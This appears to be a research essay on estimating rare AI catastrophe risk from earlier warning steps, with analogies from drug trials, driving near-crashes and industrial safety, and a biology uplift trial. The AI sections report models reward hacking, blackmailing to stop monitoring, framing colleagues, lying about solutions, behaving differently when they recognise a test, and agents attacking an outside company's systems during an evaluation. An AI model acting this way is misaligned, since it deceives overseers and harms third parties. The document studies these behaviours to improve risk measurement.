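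Analysts can add a separate chain for each route they know of, but not for routes they haven't thought of. Counting events at a later step covers more of those unknown routes, because different routes often converge shortly before the harm. For example, an agent might gain control of a power grid through a stolen password, a software fault or an operator's mistake, and a count of the sessions in which it gained control would include all three.

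### Training against the count

Once developers know which early step analysts are counting, they have good reason to make it less frequent. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the accidental sessions in the mixed example but none of the deliberate ones, which are better disguised. The rate of step 1 falls by 90%, but the probability of catastrophe falls by only 1.5%. The continuation probability of the remaining sessions rises from about 1 in 1,670 to about 1 in 170, and an analyst who still used the old figure would report a nearly tenfold drop in the probability of catastrophe.

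No experiment can check this against a catastrophe, but several have measured a minor form of misconduct alongside a more serious one. The minor form is often *reward hacking*, in which a model collects the reward for a task without doing it, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model had to cheat to earn the reward. They then gave it opportunities for worse behaviour, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

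Some of the models were first trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. Jose and Stastny hoped that a model with this belief would learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. Models trained with and without the documents all ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time, so their reward hacking rates were no use for distinguishing them. But on graver misconduct, the models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in different training runs, and those with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

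A third group of models didn't have the documents, and was trained with an instruction stating that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called *inoculation prompting*. Their rate of cheating was no lower, but they scored about the same on graver misconduct as models that had never cheated. How much graver misconduct follows from a given amount of reward hacking therefore depends on how the model learned to hack. The experiment had only four or five training runs per condition. It also tested for graver misconduct in separate staged scenarios, so it compares two tendencies of a model and doesn't measure how one step leads to another within a session.

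Training can also lower the rate of harmful answers on a standard test without removing the tendency to give them in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure computer code and harmless conversations. Training on insecure code alone makes these models give harmful answers even to questions unrelated to programming. With the mixtures, harmful answers to a standard set of questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as code, the rates at the 90% mixture rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

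They found the same pattern when they trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Inoculation prompting also left harmful behaviour that certain prompts could trigger, including harmless ones that resembled the inoculation prompt. This weakens the evidence for inoculation from Jose and Stastny's experiment, because the test scenarios may not have contained a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues add that the remedies often lowered the triggered rate as well, so a cleaner test result is still some evidence of less harmful behaviour when a trigger is present.

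A released model may show a similar gap. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in about 10% of attempts overall, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In attempts that the grader marked as cheating, however, Fable 5.2 made false statements about its solution, which at first made the grader look mistaken. It also seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The results also don't show whether Anthropic trained against this kind of cheating.

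Reducing an early behaviour can still prevent later harm. When Jose and Stastny repaired the faulty tests so that cheating no longer worked, the models never learned to cheat and did not become more inclined to more serious misconduct. A developer who removes the cause of a behaviour is more justified in using the old continuation probability than one who penalises the behaviour until a test stops detecting it. Keeping one early measure out of all training and filtering also helps, as does re-estimating the later links after each major change to the training.

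### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models notice without prompting.

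How often models mention being tested, without being asked, varies widely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which gives models hints about preferences, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, reported by Infobae, found much higher rates in a test of whether six models respect warnings. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of similar real sessions in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

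Anthropic also looks for test recognition inside the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports internal readings connecting test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The card gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint. An analyst would need that estimate to correct the rate measured for an early step.

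These percentages come from different models and methods, so they can't be compared directly, but there is good reason to expect more distortion in tests of late steps. Testers can copy an early step, such as looking for a password, almost unchanged from ordinary work. To test whether an agent would seize a power grid, they have to build a convincing grid and give the agent a chance to seize it. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. Elaborate scenarios contain more of all three. Lateness isn't the only factor, though, since respecting warnings is a fairly ordinary behaviour and the models still recognised the test for it most of the time.

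Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour a lot. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. If an analyst took the rate of step 3 from real use but measured the last three links in tests, and recognition lowered each link by the same factor as Fable 5.2's cheating, the product would be too low by a factor of more than 100.

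Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test and real sessions were only approximately matched. A model's guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than recognizing the test. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

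Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether recognition has much effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. An analyst can't apply a standard correction because neither the size nor the direction of the effect is settled.

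Discarding the sessions in which a model mentions a test is probably a weak remedy, because it would leave many affected sessions in the record. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. They could distinguish test prompts from real ones using each model's internal activity, yet at least 93.9% of the outputs they checked contained no sign of recognition. The internal signal on a given prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test. Heidari and colleagues also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

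Anthropic has responded by making its tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, but doesn't intend to rely on them alone. Comparing tests with matched real sessions, as Hsu and Arnesen did, goes further because it measures the size and direction of the distortion. But this only works for steps that are common in real use, and there are few or no real sessions to compare for the late steps, where the distortion is probably worst.

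### Late steps seen in unusual circumstances

All of these problems are reasons to count later steps, but the few late steps observed may also be atypical. Someone may have staged them, or they may come from an unusual task, so their continuation probability may not apply to ordinary sessions.

Jaipersaud and Creager show that the setup of a test can greatly change how often a model acts harmfully. They placed 94 of their conflicts in a simulated mailbox and ran each of three versions 1,880 times. When the relevant messages were open and the prompt stated that only the harmful action would save the goal, the model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs. When it had to work this out from the open messages, the rate fell to 25.4%. When it also had to find the messages, the rate was 2.8%, about a sixteenth of the first figure.

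The lowest figure, 2.8%, is not necessarily the most realistic. In 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, and it acted harmfully in about one in six of the remaining runs. A more capable agent might find the messages more often and so act harmfully more often, without any change in what it does once it understands the conflict. An estimate based on the 2.8% would therefore go out of date as the model got better at searching a mailbox.

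Even a late step can be an artefact of a test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Tests can also cause real trouble. Business Standard recounts that in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked an outside company's systems while trying to get information about it. An analyst can reasonably count this as a late step, since the agents acted outside the environment in which they had permission to work. But its rate applies to cybersecurity evaluations, and dividing it by the number of ordinary office sessions would be misleading. The agents also shared one evaluation, so treating each as an independent event would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

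## What happened in fields where the final harm could be counted?

Doctors, road safety researchers and industrial managers have relied on precursors for decades. Unlike analysts of AI catastrophe, they can later count the deaths or crashes and check whether the conclusions they drew from a precursor were right. Several trusted precursors turned out to be misleading, usually because they had different causes from the harm.

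### Drugs that suppressed the precursor

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. *Preliminary report* (1989), on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, describes these beats as a risk factor for sudden death, but adds that nobody knew whether suppressing them with drugs reduced the risk. The beats are two or three steps removed from death. They may set off a fast, disordered rhythm, and the heart may then stop pumping blood. Doctors hoped that suppressing the beats would prevent the later steps.

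The trial admitted only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress, so every patient counted as a success on the precursor before the comparison began. It then assigned them at random to the drug or a placebo. For the drugs encainide and flecainide, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disordered heart rhythm, but 43 patients on a drug died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

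Counting later warning events, which are closer to death than an extra heartbeat is, would not have helped. Fainting, survivable fast heart rhythms and repeat heart attacks were no more common with the drugs than with placebo, so an analyst who counted only these events would have concluded that the drugs did neither harm nor good.

Drug company records on more than 3,000 patients had also shown no sign of the danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an early discussion of the results. People with heart disease often die anyway, so showing that a drug is killing some of them requires a comparison with similar untreated patients.

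One small earlier trial did contain a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a comparison of lorcainide, another drug of this type, with placebo in 95 patients. Among the patients still available for examination in the sixth week, severe irregular rhythms appeared in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on placebo. The original researchers still called lorcainide effective against irregular rhythms, and said they hadn't designed the study to assess survival. Some of the improvement may have come from the deaths of the sickest patients, who could no longer be examined.

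Investigators tested the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial and ended that one early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of both trials, reports that they stopped because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and because a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

### Why correlation is not enough

In 1989, the year of the trial's first results, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid substitute outcome. A substitute is valid if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the real outcome. He turned this into four conditions:

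1. The treatment changes the substitute.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The substitute is correlated with the real outcome.
4. For patients with the same value of the substitute, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome.

With *T* for the real outcome, *S* for the substitute and *Z* for the treatment, the fourth condition is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

The extra heartbeats met the third condition, which is why doctors trusted them, but not the fourth. Suppose that half of untreated patients have frequent extra beats, and that 6% of these patients die, compared with 2% of the others. The overall death rate is 4%. A drug then cuts the share with frequent beats to 10%. If nothing else changed, the death rate would fall to 2.4%. But if the drug also adds four percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way, the death rate rises to 6.4%. Patients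 with frequent beats still die more often than the others, but that correlation can no longer be used to judge the drug.

For the AI agent in the five-step chain, the fourth condition means that a change to the agent must not affect the continuation probability or the probability of harm in sessions that never reach the step.

The condition is hard to establish even in medicine. Researchers need a count of real outcomes to test it, and even if they find no effect of the treatment beyond what the substitute captures, that does not prove there is none. A substitute that works for one drug may fail for another that acts on the body differently. Later statisticians therefore compared many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the substitute also had larger effects on the real outcome.

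### Adding milder events to the count

Trial designers can instead keep the real outcome and add milder ones. A *composite outcome* counts a patient as soon as any of several events happens, such as death, a heart attack or a hospital admission. Because more patients have an event, the trial needs fewer patients for the same statistical power. But the result largely reflects the most common event, which is rarely death.

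*Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González et al., 2007) reviewed 114 trials. The typical relative risk reduction was 8% for death and 33% for the components that mattered least to patients. A reader who took the composite result as the effect on death would usually have overestimated how much the treatment reduced deaths.

Adding milder events can also hide harm. If 200 more patients in each arm of the arrhythmia trial had suffered a non-fatal event, the composite would have counted 263 patients on the drugs and 226 on placebo. The drugs would have appeared to raise the risk by about 15%, which would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold, even though they more than doubled the death rate.

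### Near-crashes in place of crashes

Road safety researchers have built the same kind of composite from crashes and near-crashes. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars and recorded a year of everyday driving. This produced only 69 crashes with video, but 761 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. A near-crash is about as late as a precursor can be. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) examined what researchers gain and lose by counting both kinds of event together.

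To treat near-crashes as a good substitute for crashes, the researchers required that the two have the same or similar causes and that their frequencies rise and fall together in different settings. They then compared the conditions in both kinds of event with those in 17,344 randomly chosen samples of ordinary driving. The driver was drowsy in 14 of the 69 crashes and in 599 of the ordinary samples. Dividing the odds of drowsiness in a crash (14 to 55) by the odds in ordinary driving (599 to 16,745) gives an *odds ratio* of 7.12.

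| Condition | Odds ratio, crashes only (95% range) | Odds ratio, near-crashes added (95% range) | Factor by which the condition raises the share of events that are crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy driver | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) | 1.65 |
| Distracted driver | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) | 1.30 |
| Poor road surface | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) | 1.99 |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) | 1.60 |
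| Dusk, dawn or darkness | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) | 1.16 |

Adding near-crashes narrows every range and makes the effect of lighting statistically significant. It also lowers every estimate. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows why. On dry roads, 51 of 705 dangerous events were crashes (7%), compared with 18 of 125 (14%) on poor surfaces. Slippery roads make dangerous events more frequent and more likely to end in a crash, but the combined count measures only the first effect. Multiplying the combined odds ratio by the last column gives the estimate from crashes alone.

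The error formula combines the gain in precision and the loss of validity into a total error. We estimate the bias from the gap between the two estimates, after subtracting the part of its square expected by chance. By this rough calculation, adding near-crashes reduces the total error for distraction and lighting, increases it for drowsiness and road surface, and makes little difference for weather. For drowsiness, the log error rises from 0.30 to about 0.43, but with a quarter as much driving, adding near-crashes would lower it from 0.60 to about 0.47. This fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion that near-crashes are useful when a study is too small to yield enough crashes.

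They also found that crash and near-crash counts were almost perfectly correlated across road surfaces, with an R-squared of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is weaker support than it looks, because most driving is on dry roads, so both counts are bound to be highest there. There was one crash for every 13 near-crashes on dry roads and one for every near-crash on snow, although there were only four of each on snow.

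Knipling objects in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that crashes and near-crashes differ most in their causes. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of the crashes and 7.8% of the near-crashes. The actions that set off the two kinds of event correlated at only 0.18. For example, 155 near-crashes but no crashes began with the driver approaching a vehicle moving at a slower, constant speed. A habit that led only to this situation would look dangerous in data combining crashes and near-crashes, even though it had caused no crashes. Guo and colleagues suggest treating the odds ratio from the combined data as a lower bound. It was lower than the ratio from crashes alone for all five conditions they tested, but a habit of this kind could be an exception.

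Fatigue is a more serious problem for near-crash data. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake or swerve, so a precursor defined by evasive action will tend to miss the event. Knipling found that a sleeping truck driver was the main cause of only one event in a set of 915 dangerous events involving trucks (0.1%), compared with 3.8% of serious truck crashes. In other data, truck drivers had 1.9 times as many dangerous events when observers rated them less fatigued, and the rate was lowest before dawn, when crashes from falling asleep are most common. A regulator who used this rate to set limits on driving hours could conclude that tired drivers were safer. In the 100-Car data, by contrast, drowsiness raised the rate of near-crashes. The truck data covered a different mix of driving and used a wider definition of a dangerous event.

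Even the crashes in the 100-Car study are a doubtful standard for serious harm. Any contact with an object counted as a crash, and Knipling notes that police recorded only 12 of the 69, five of them with injuries. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, found a severe mismatch between near-crashes and crashes in which the car struck the vehicle ahead. They concluded that these crashes, not the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety.

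### Choosing how severe a conflict must be

The number of near-crashes per crash depends heavily on how researchers look for them. The 100-Car study found 11 near-crashes per crash. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, which covers a much larger American driving study, reports 2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes, or fewer than two near-crashes per crash. An analyst who took the probability that a dangerous event ends in a crash from one study and applied it to the other would have been wrong by a factor of more than four.

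One response is to grade the near-crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) compares 2,000 hand-rated near-crashes from the larger study with crashes of four severities and with normal driving. It recommends using near-crashes to model events of moderate and high severity, but concludes that extreme crashes still need better substitutes.

Another response is to measure severity on a continuous scale. *Time to collision* is the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so a crash has a value of zero. Researchers choose a threshold, fit a curve to the conflicts that come closer than that, and extend the curve to zero. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. For a threshold of *h* seconds, the probability that a conflict beyond the threshold is a crash is

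(1 + *ξh*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* describes how spread out the severe conflicts are and *ξ* describes how quickly the extreme ones become rare. This method needs no crash records, but the answer is very sensitive to *ξ*. With *h* = 1.5 seconds and *σ* = 0.3, the formula gives 1.7% if *ξ* is 0.1 and 0.1% if *ξ* is −0.1. At −0.2 it makes a crash impossible. With 100 conflicts beyond the threshold, an error of 0.1 in *ξ* is quite ordinary.

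Choosing the threshold therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the step. If the threshold admits mild conflicts, the curve may not fit the severe ones and the crash estimate becomes biased, but if it is very strict, too few conflicts remain and the variance is high. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* cites rules of thumb that keep the most extreme 5%, 10% or 12% of observations. Its own method fits one curve to ordinary conflicts and another to extreme ones, and estimates the threshold between them. At three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, this method estimated crashes better than the older methods it was compared with.

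*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) directly tests whether events later in the sequence leading to harm predict it better. The researchers simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds and compared the results with police crash records. When the simulated drivers followed a model trained on real traffic, extrapolating from their conflicts (close calls) gave crash rates in line with the records, but counting the simulated crashes gave poor predictions. The training data contained many close calls but hardly any crashes, so the model had learned how people get into conflicts but not how they crash. Conflicts from a standard rule-based simulation gave no meaningful predictions, perhaps because the researchers had not calibrated it to those intersections.

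Much earlier precursors are easier to collect but harder to use for estimating the number of crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded by cars using Google's navigation software with ten years of police crash reports. Roads with more hard braking had significantly more crashes in both Virginia and California, and 18 times as many road segments had recorded hard braking as had recorded crashes. But the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Hard braking can therefore help a road agency find dangerous places within a state, but estimating crashes in one state with the other's coefficient would give badly wrong results.

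### The accident triangle and Texas City

Workplace safety has a precursor theory older than any of these studies. In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, drew on more than 75,000 accident reports and proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. He concluded that a company that reduced its minor accidents would also have fewer major ones.

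A stable ratio isn't enough to support this conclusion. *The Heterogeneity Principle* attributes to Heinrich the further theory that serious accidents, minor accidents and harmless errors have the same or very similar causes, and that chance largely determines how bad the result is. If that's true, fewer small accidents should mean fewer deaths. But if the causes are different, a factory could prevent hundreds of cut fingers by issuing better gloves without making anyone less likely to fall from the roof.

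Heinrich's files are lost, so nobody can check his figures, and later counts gave different ratios. In 1966 Frank Bird analyzed 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. British data from the mid-1990s had 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death. Some of the variation comes from different definitions and some from the type of work. A 1991 study found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death in confined spaces. Applying Heinrich's ratio there would underestimate the serious cases by a factor of about 24.

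The causes of accidents also change with severity. Knipling reports that 36% of fatal American truck crashes in 2012 happened at night, compared with 18% of those that only damaged property. Head-on collisions in which a car crossed the centre of the road accounted for 17.7% of fatal crashes but 0.2% of crashes that only damaged property. In *The Heinrich Accident Triangle* (2010), Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl found that deaths in oil and gas had stopped falling for five to eight years while minor accidents fell considerably. They attributed this to managers concentrating on small, frequent accidents.

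The triangle still has a reasonable defence. Anderson and Denkl found that the original ratios held for large datasets covering many activities, so the triangle may describe an industry as a whole even if it does not hold at a single site. In *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf argue that critics often treat the ratios and the theory of common causes as one claim, although either could be true without the other. They compared the causes of British railway incidents of different severity and found significant differences for only 3 of 21 types of cause. Heinrich's theory may be close to the truth for incidents of one general kind within one industry.

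Personal injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a vent system and out of the top of its stack, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistakenly taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Those rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, and a company can reduce them without repairing faulty equipment such as level gauges.

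The US Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, and these were a much better precursor than minor injuries. Eight events are enough to estimate a rate with a log error of about 0.35, and the main thing left to judge was how often a cloud would ignite. The refinery had far more data on minor injuries, but those data had almost no bearing on explosions. Investigators chose this case because of the disaster, so we can't use it to estimate how often low injury rates are misleading, but it shows that injury rates can fall while a plant remains extremely dangerous.

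### What carries over to AI

In all three fields, the validity of warning events depended more on whether they shared a cause with the harm than on how close they were to it. Counting later events therefore helps only if they come about in the same way as the harm. Non-fatal heart events are close to death, but counting them did not reveal that the drugs were killing people. Simulated crashes predicted real crashes less accurately than simulated conflicts did. A near-crash is the last step before a collision, but near-crash counts largely miss drivers who fall asleep.

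Before collecting any data, an analyst of AI risk can ask which changes would reduce the precursor and whether the same changes would reduce the harm by a similar factor. For driving studies, Knipling recommends defining the target crashes first, choosing precursors that match them, and pairing specific events with specific outcomes, such as hard braking with collisions in traffic. An AI developer could likewise count attempts to conceal actions separately from accidental access, instead of adding them up as "incidents".

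Knipling then tells researchers to weight their precursors until the conditions in which they occur match those of real crashes, which can't be done for AI because there are no catastrophes to match. Prentice's fourth condition also requires real outcomes. Investigators in the arrhythmia trial found that the drugs were harmful only because they counted 89 deaths, and Guo and colleagues could calculate the bias from near-crashes only because they had 69 crashes. Without those counts, the drugs would have looked successful, and the narrower ranges in the driving study would have seemed to have no drawback.

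Developers can count lesser harms, such as data leaks or damage to a customer's systems, and check whether their precursors predict them. A precursor that fails to predict small harms is unlikely to predict large ones if they have the same causes. But a precursor that predicts small harms may still fail to predict large ones. Near-crashes predicted 69 mostly minor collisions fairly well, but fatal truck crashes differ from minor ones in when, where and how they happen. An AI catastrophe could differ from a data leak by at least as much.

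## What do early steps add when an AI study sees few final successes?

Researchers who want to know whether AI can help with something dangerous often set a harmless version of the task and count how many people or models finish it. If the task is hard, almost none do, and most of the evidence comes from the early steps. Two such studies, one with novices in a biology laboratory and one with AI models attacking a simulated network, recorded a few completions, so we can compare the early steps with the final results. Both studies concern capability, since the participants and models were trying to finish. Finishing a test is only a precursor of harm, but it can stand in for the final outcome when we ask how well early steps predict later ones.

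### A trial with nine completions

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for eight weeks. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants practised measuring liquids, then moved on to growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA.

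The trial's one preregistered main outcome was finishing cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A test for a benefit from the models showed no sign of one (P = 0.759). But the interval is so wide that the models could have more than doubled completions or cut them by three quarters.

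The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a separate survey of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rate observed without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

With only nine completions, it is hard to tell whether the models helped. If they made no difference, the chance that exactly four of the nine finishers would come from the model group is about 24%. If they raised the completion rate by 42%, a moderate benefit, the chance is about 18%. The main result is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with no effect as with that benefit.

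### What the earlier tasks showed

More people finished the earlier tasks. For cell culture, the success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, it was 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Both P values come from one-sided tests, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this evidence is only suggestive. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

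Each task also had a *milestone*, an intermediate step whose completion the researchers could check. The table gives how many people reached each milestone and how many finished each task, calculated from the published rates and ratios. In each pair, the first figure is for the group without models.

| Task | Reached the milestone | Finished the task | Finishers as a share of those at the milestone |
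|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 / 58 | 42 / 53 | 86% / 91% |
| DNA assembly | 18 / 22 | 14 / 12 | 78% / 55% |
| Virus production | 10 / 10 | 9 / 14 | – |
| RNA measurement | 7 / 14 | 5 / 8 | 71% / 57% |

In DNA assembly, the model group was ahead at the milestone but behind at the end. In RNA measurement, twice as many people in the model group reached the milestone, but a smaller share of them finished. Both differences could easily be chance. If real, they still would not show that the models hindered anyone later. If the models enabled some weaker participants to reach the milestone, those people would lower the share who finished, even if the models helped at every stage.

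The virus production row has no final column because the milestone turned out to be unnecessary for finishing the task. Fourteen people in the model group finished but only ten reached the milestone, so at least four finished without it. The milestone and the final criterion measured different things, and the researchers had lowered the final threshold after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group. An analyst who counted only the milestone would have seen ten people in each group and missed that more people finished in the model group.

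The finishing counts also show how multiplying average rates can mislead. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who finished both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the whole sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, we would expect about 1.7 people without models and 2.2 with them to finish both. In fact, five people without models and four with them did. People who could do one difficult task were more likely to manage the other, just as the deliberate sessions in the invented mixture passed one link after another.

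This also shows that a gain on one task may not lead to more final successes. The model group had five more people who produced a virus, but one fewer who both produced a virus and assembled the DNA.

### A lead at 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, such as starting a task or requesting the right materials. A larger share of the model group completed each step except the final step of DNA assembly.

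If the steps were independent and the models gave no help, the model group would lead at 21 or more of the 22 steps in about one in 180,000 trials. But the steps are nested, so an early lead tends to persist even if the models give no further help. The 22 comparisons are therefore closer to four independent ones, one for each task, and even those are related because the same people attempted all four tasks. The 22 steps also include a laxer version of the virus production milestone, so they leave out the one milestone at which the model group had no lead.

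A better method uses only the furthest step each person reached. This is *ordinal regression*, so called because it uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each task, Hong and colleagues fitted a model in which

odds of reaching step *j* with models = OR × odds of reaching step *j* without models

Each step has its own baseline odds, but the odds ratio (OR) is the same for every step in a task. Each person counts once per task, so the nested steps no longer exaggerate the evidence. The estimated probability that the OR is above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

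This increases statistical power, because a participant who gets halfway adds more information than another zero. But using a single odds ratio means assuming that the help lasts to the end, which is what we want to find out. That assumption looks reasonable in cell culture, where the odds ratio is about 1.7 at the milestone and 1.8 at the end. In DNA assembly, the odds ratio falls from about 1.3 to 0.8. With so few finishers, that fall may be noise, but the regression would show an overall benefit whether or not the fall is real, because most of the information comes from the early steps, which more people complete.

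### Borrowing strength from other tasks

Combining the tasks can also get more from the data. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which each participant has a level of skill and the effect of AI access varies by task. The model treats the task effects as draws from a common distribution. This *partial pooling* pulls the estimate for a task with few successes towards the average of the others.

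For a typical new task of this kind, the model estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three-task sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but results from the other tasks raised the model's estimate above 1, to 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

Pooling cut the log error for the sequence from about 0.61 to 0.31. The trial would have needed almost four times as many participants to get the same improvement from completions alone. Some of the extra precision comes from data on the other tasks, and some from the assumption that a benefit in measuring liquids or growing cells is evidence about the benefit in assembling DNA.

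The participants' chat logs give a reason to doubt that assumption. The AI models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. Comparing the statistical models doesn't settle the question either. On the measure used to choose between them, the pooled model scored −309.0 and the model with unrelated task effects scored −310.8, which is close to a tie. Five tasks are too few to tell how much the effects differ.

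### Hidden help, or help that stops early?

Some of these analyses deserve more trust than others. The researchers registered the main outcome before the work began and specified the tests of individual tasks before they learned who was in which group. They added the pooled model afterwards because completion rates were low, and their analysis of the 22 steps was exploratory. The pooled model's 85.5% would be more convincing if they had chosen the model in advance, since other analysts might have combined the tasks differently. However, Hong and colleagues tried three other models and found broadly similar pooled estimates.

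The trial may have missed a real benefit from the models because the main outcome was too rare. The cell culture result makes this plausible. If the models had raised completion of the whole sequence by 25%, the same as for cell culture, we would expect about six completions instead of five, and a trial of this size could not detect that difference.

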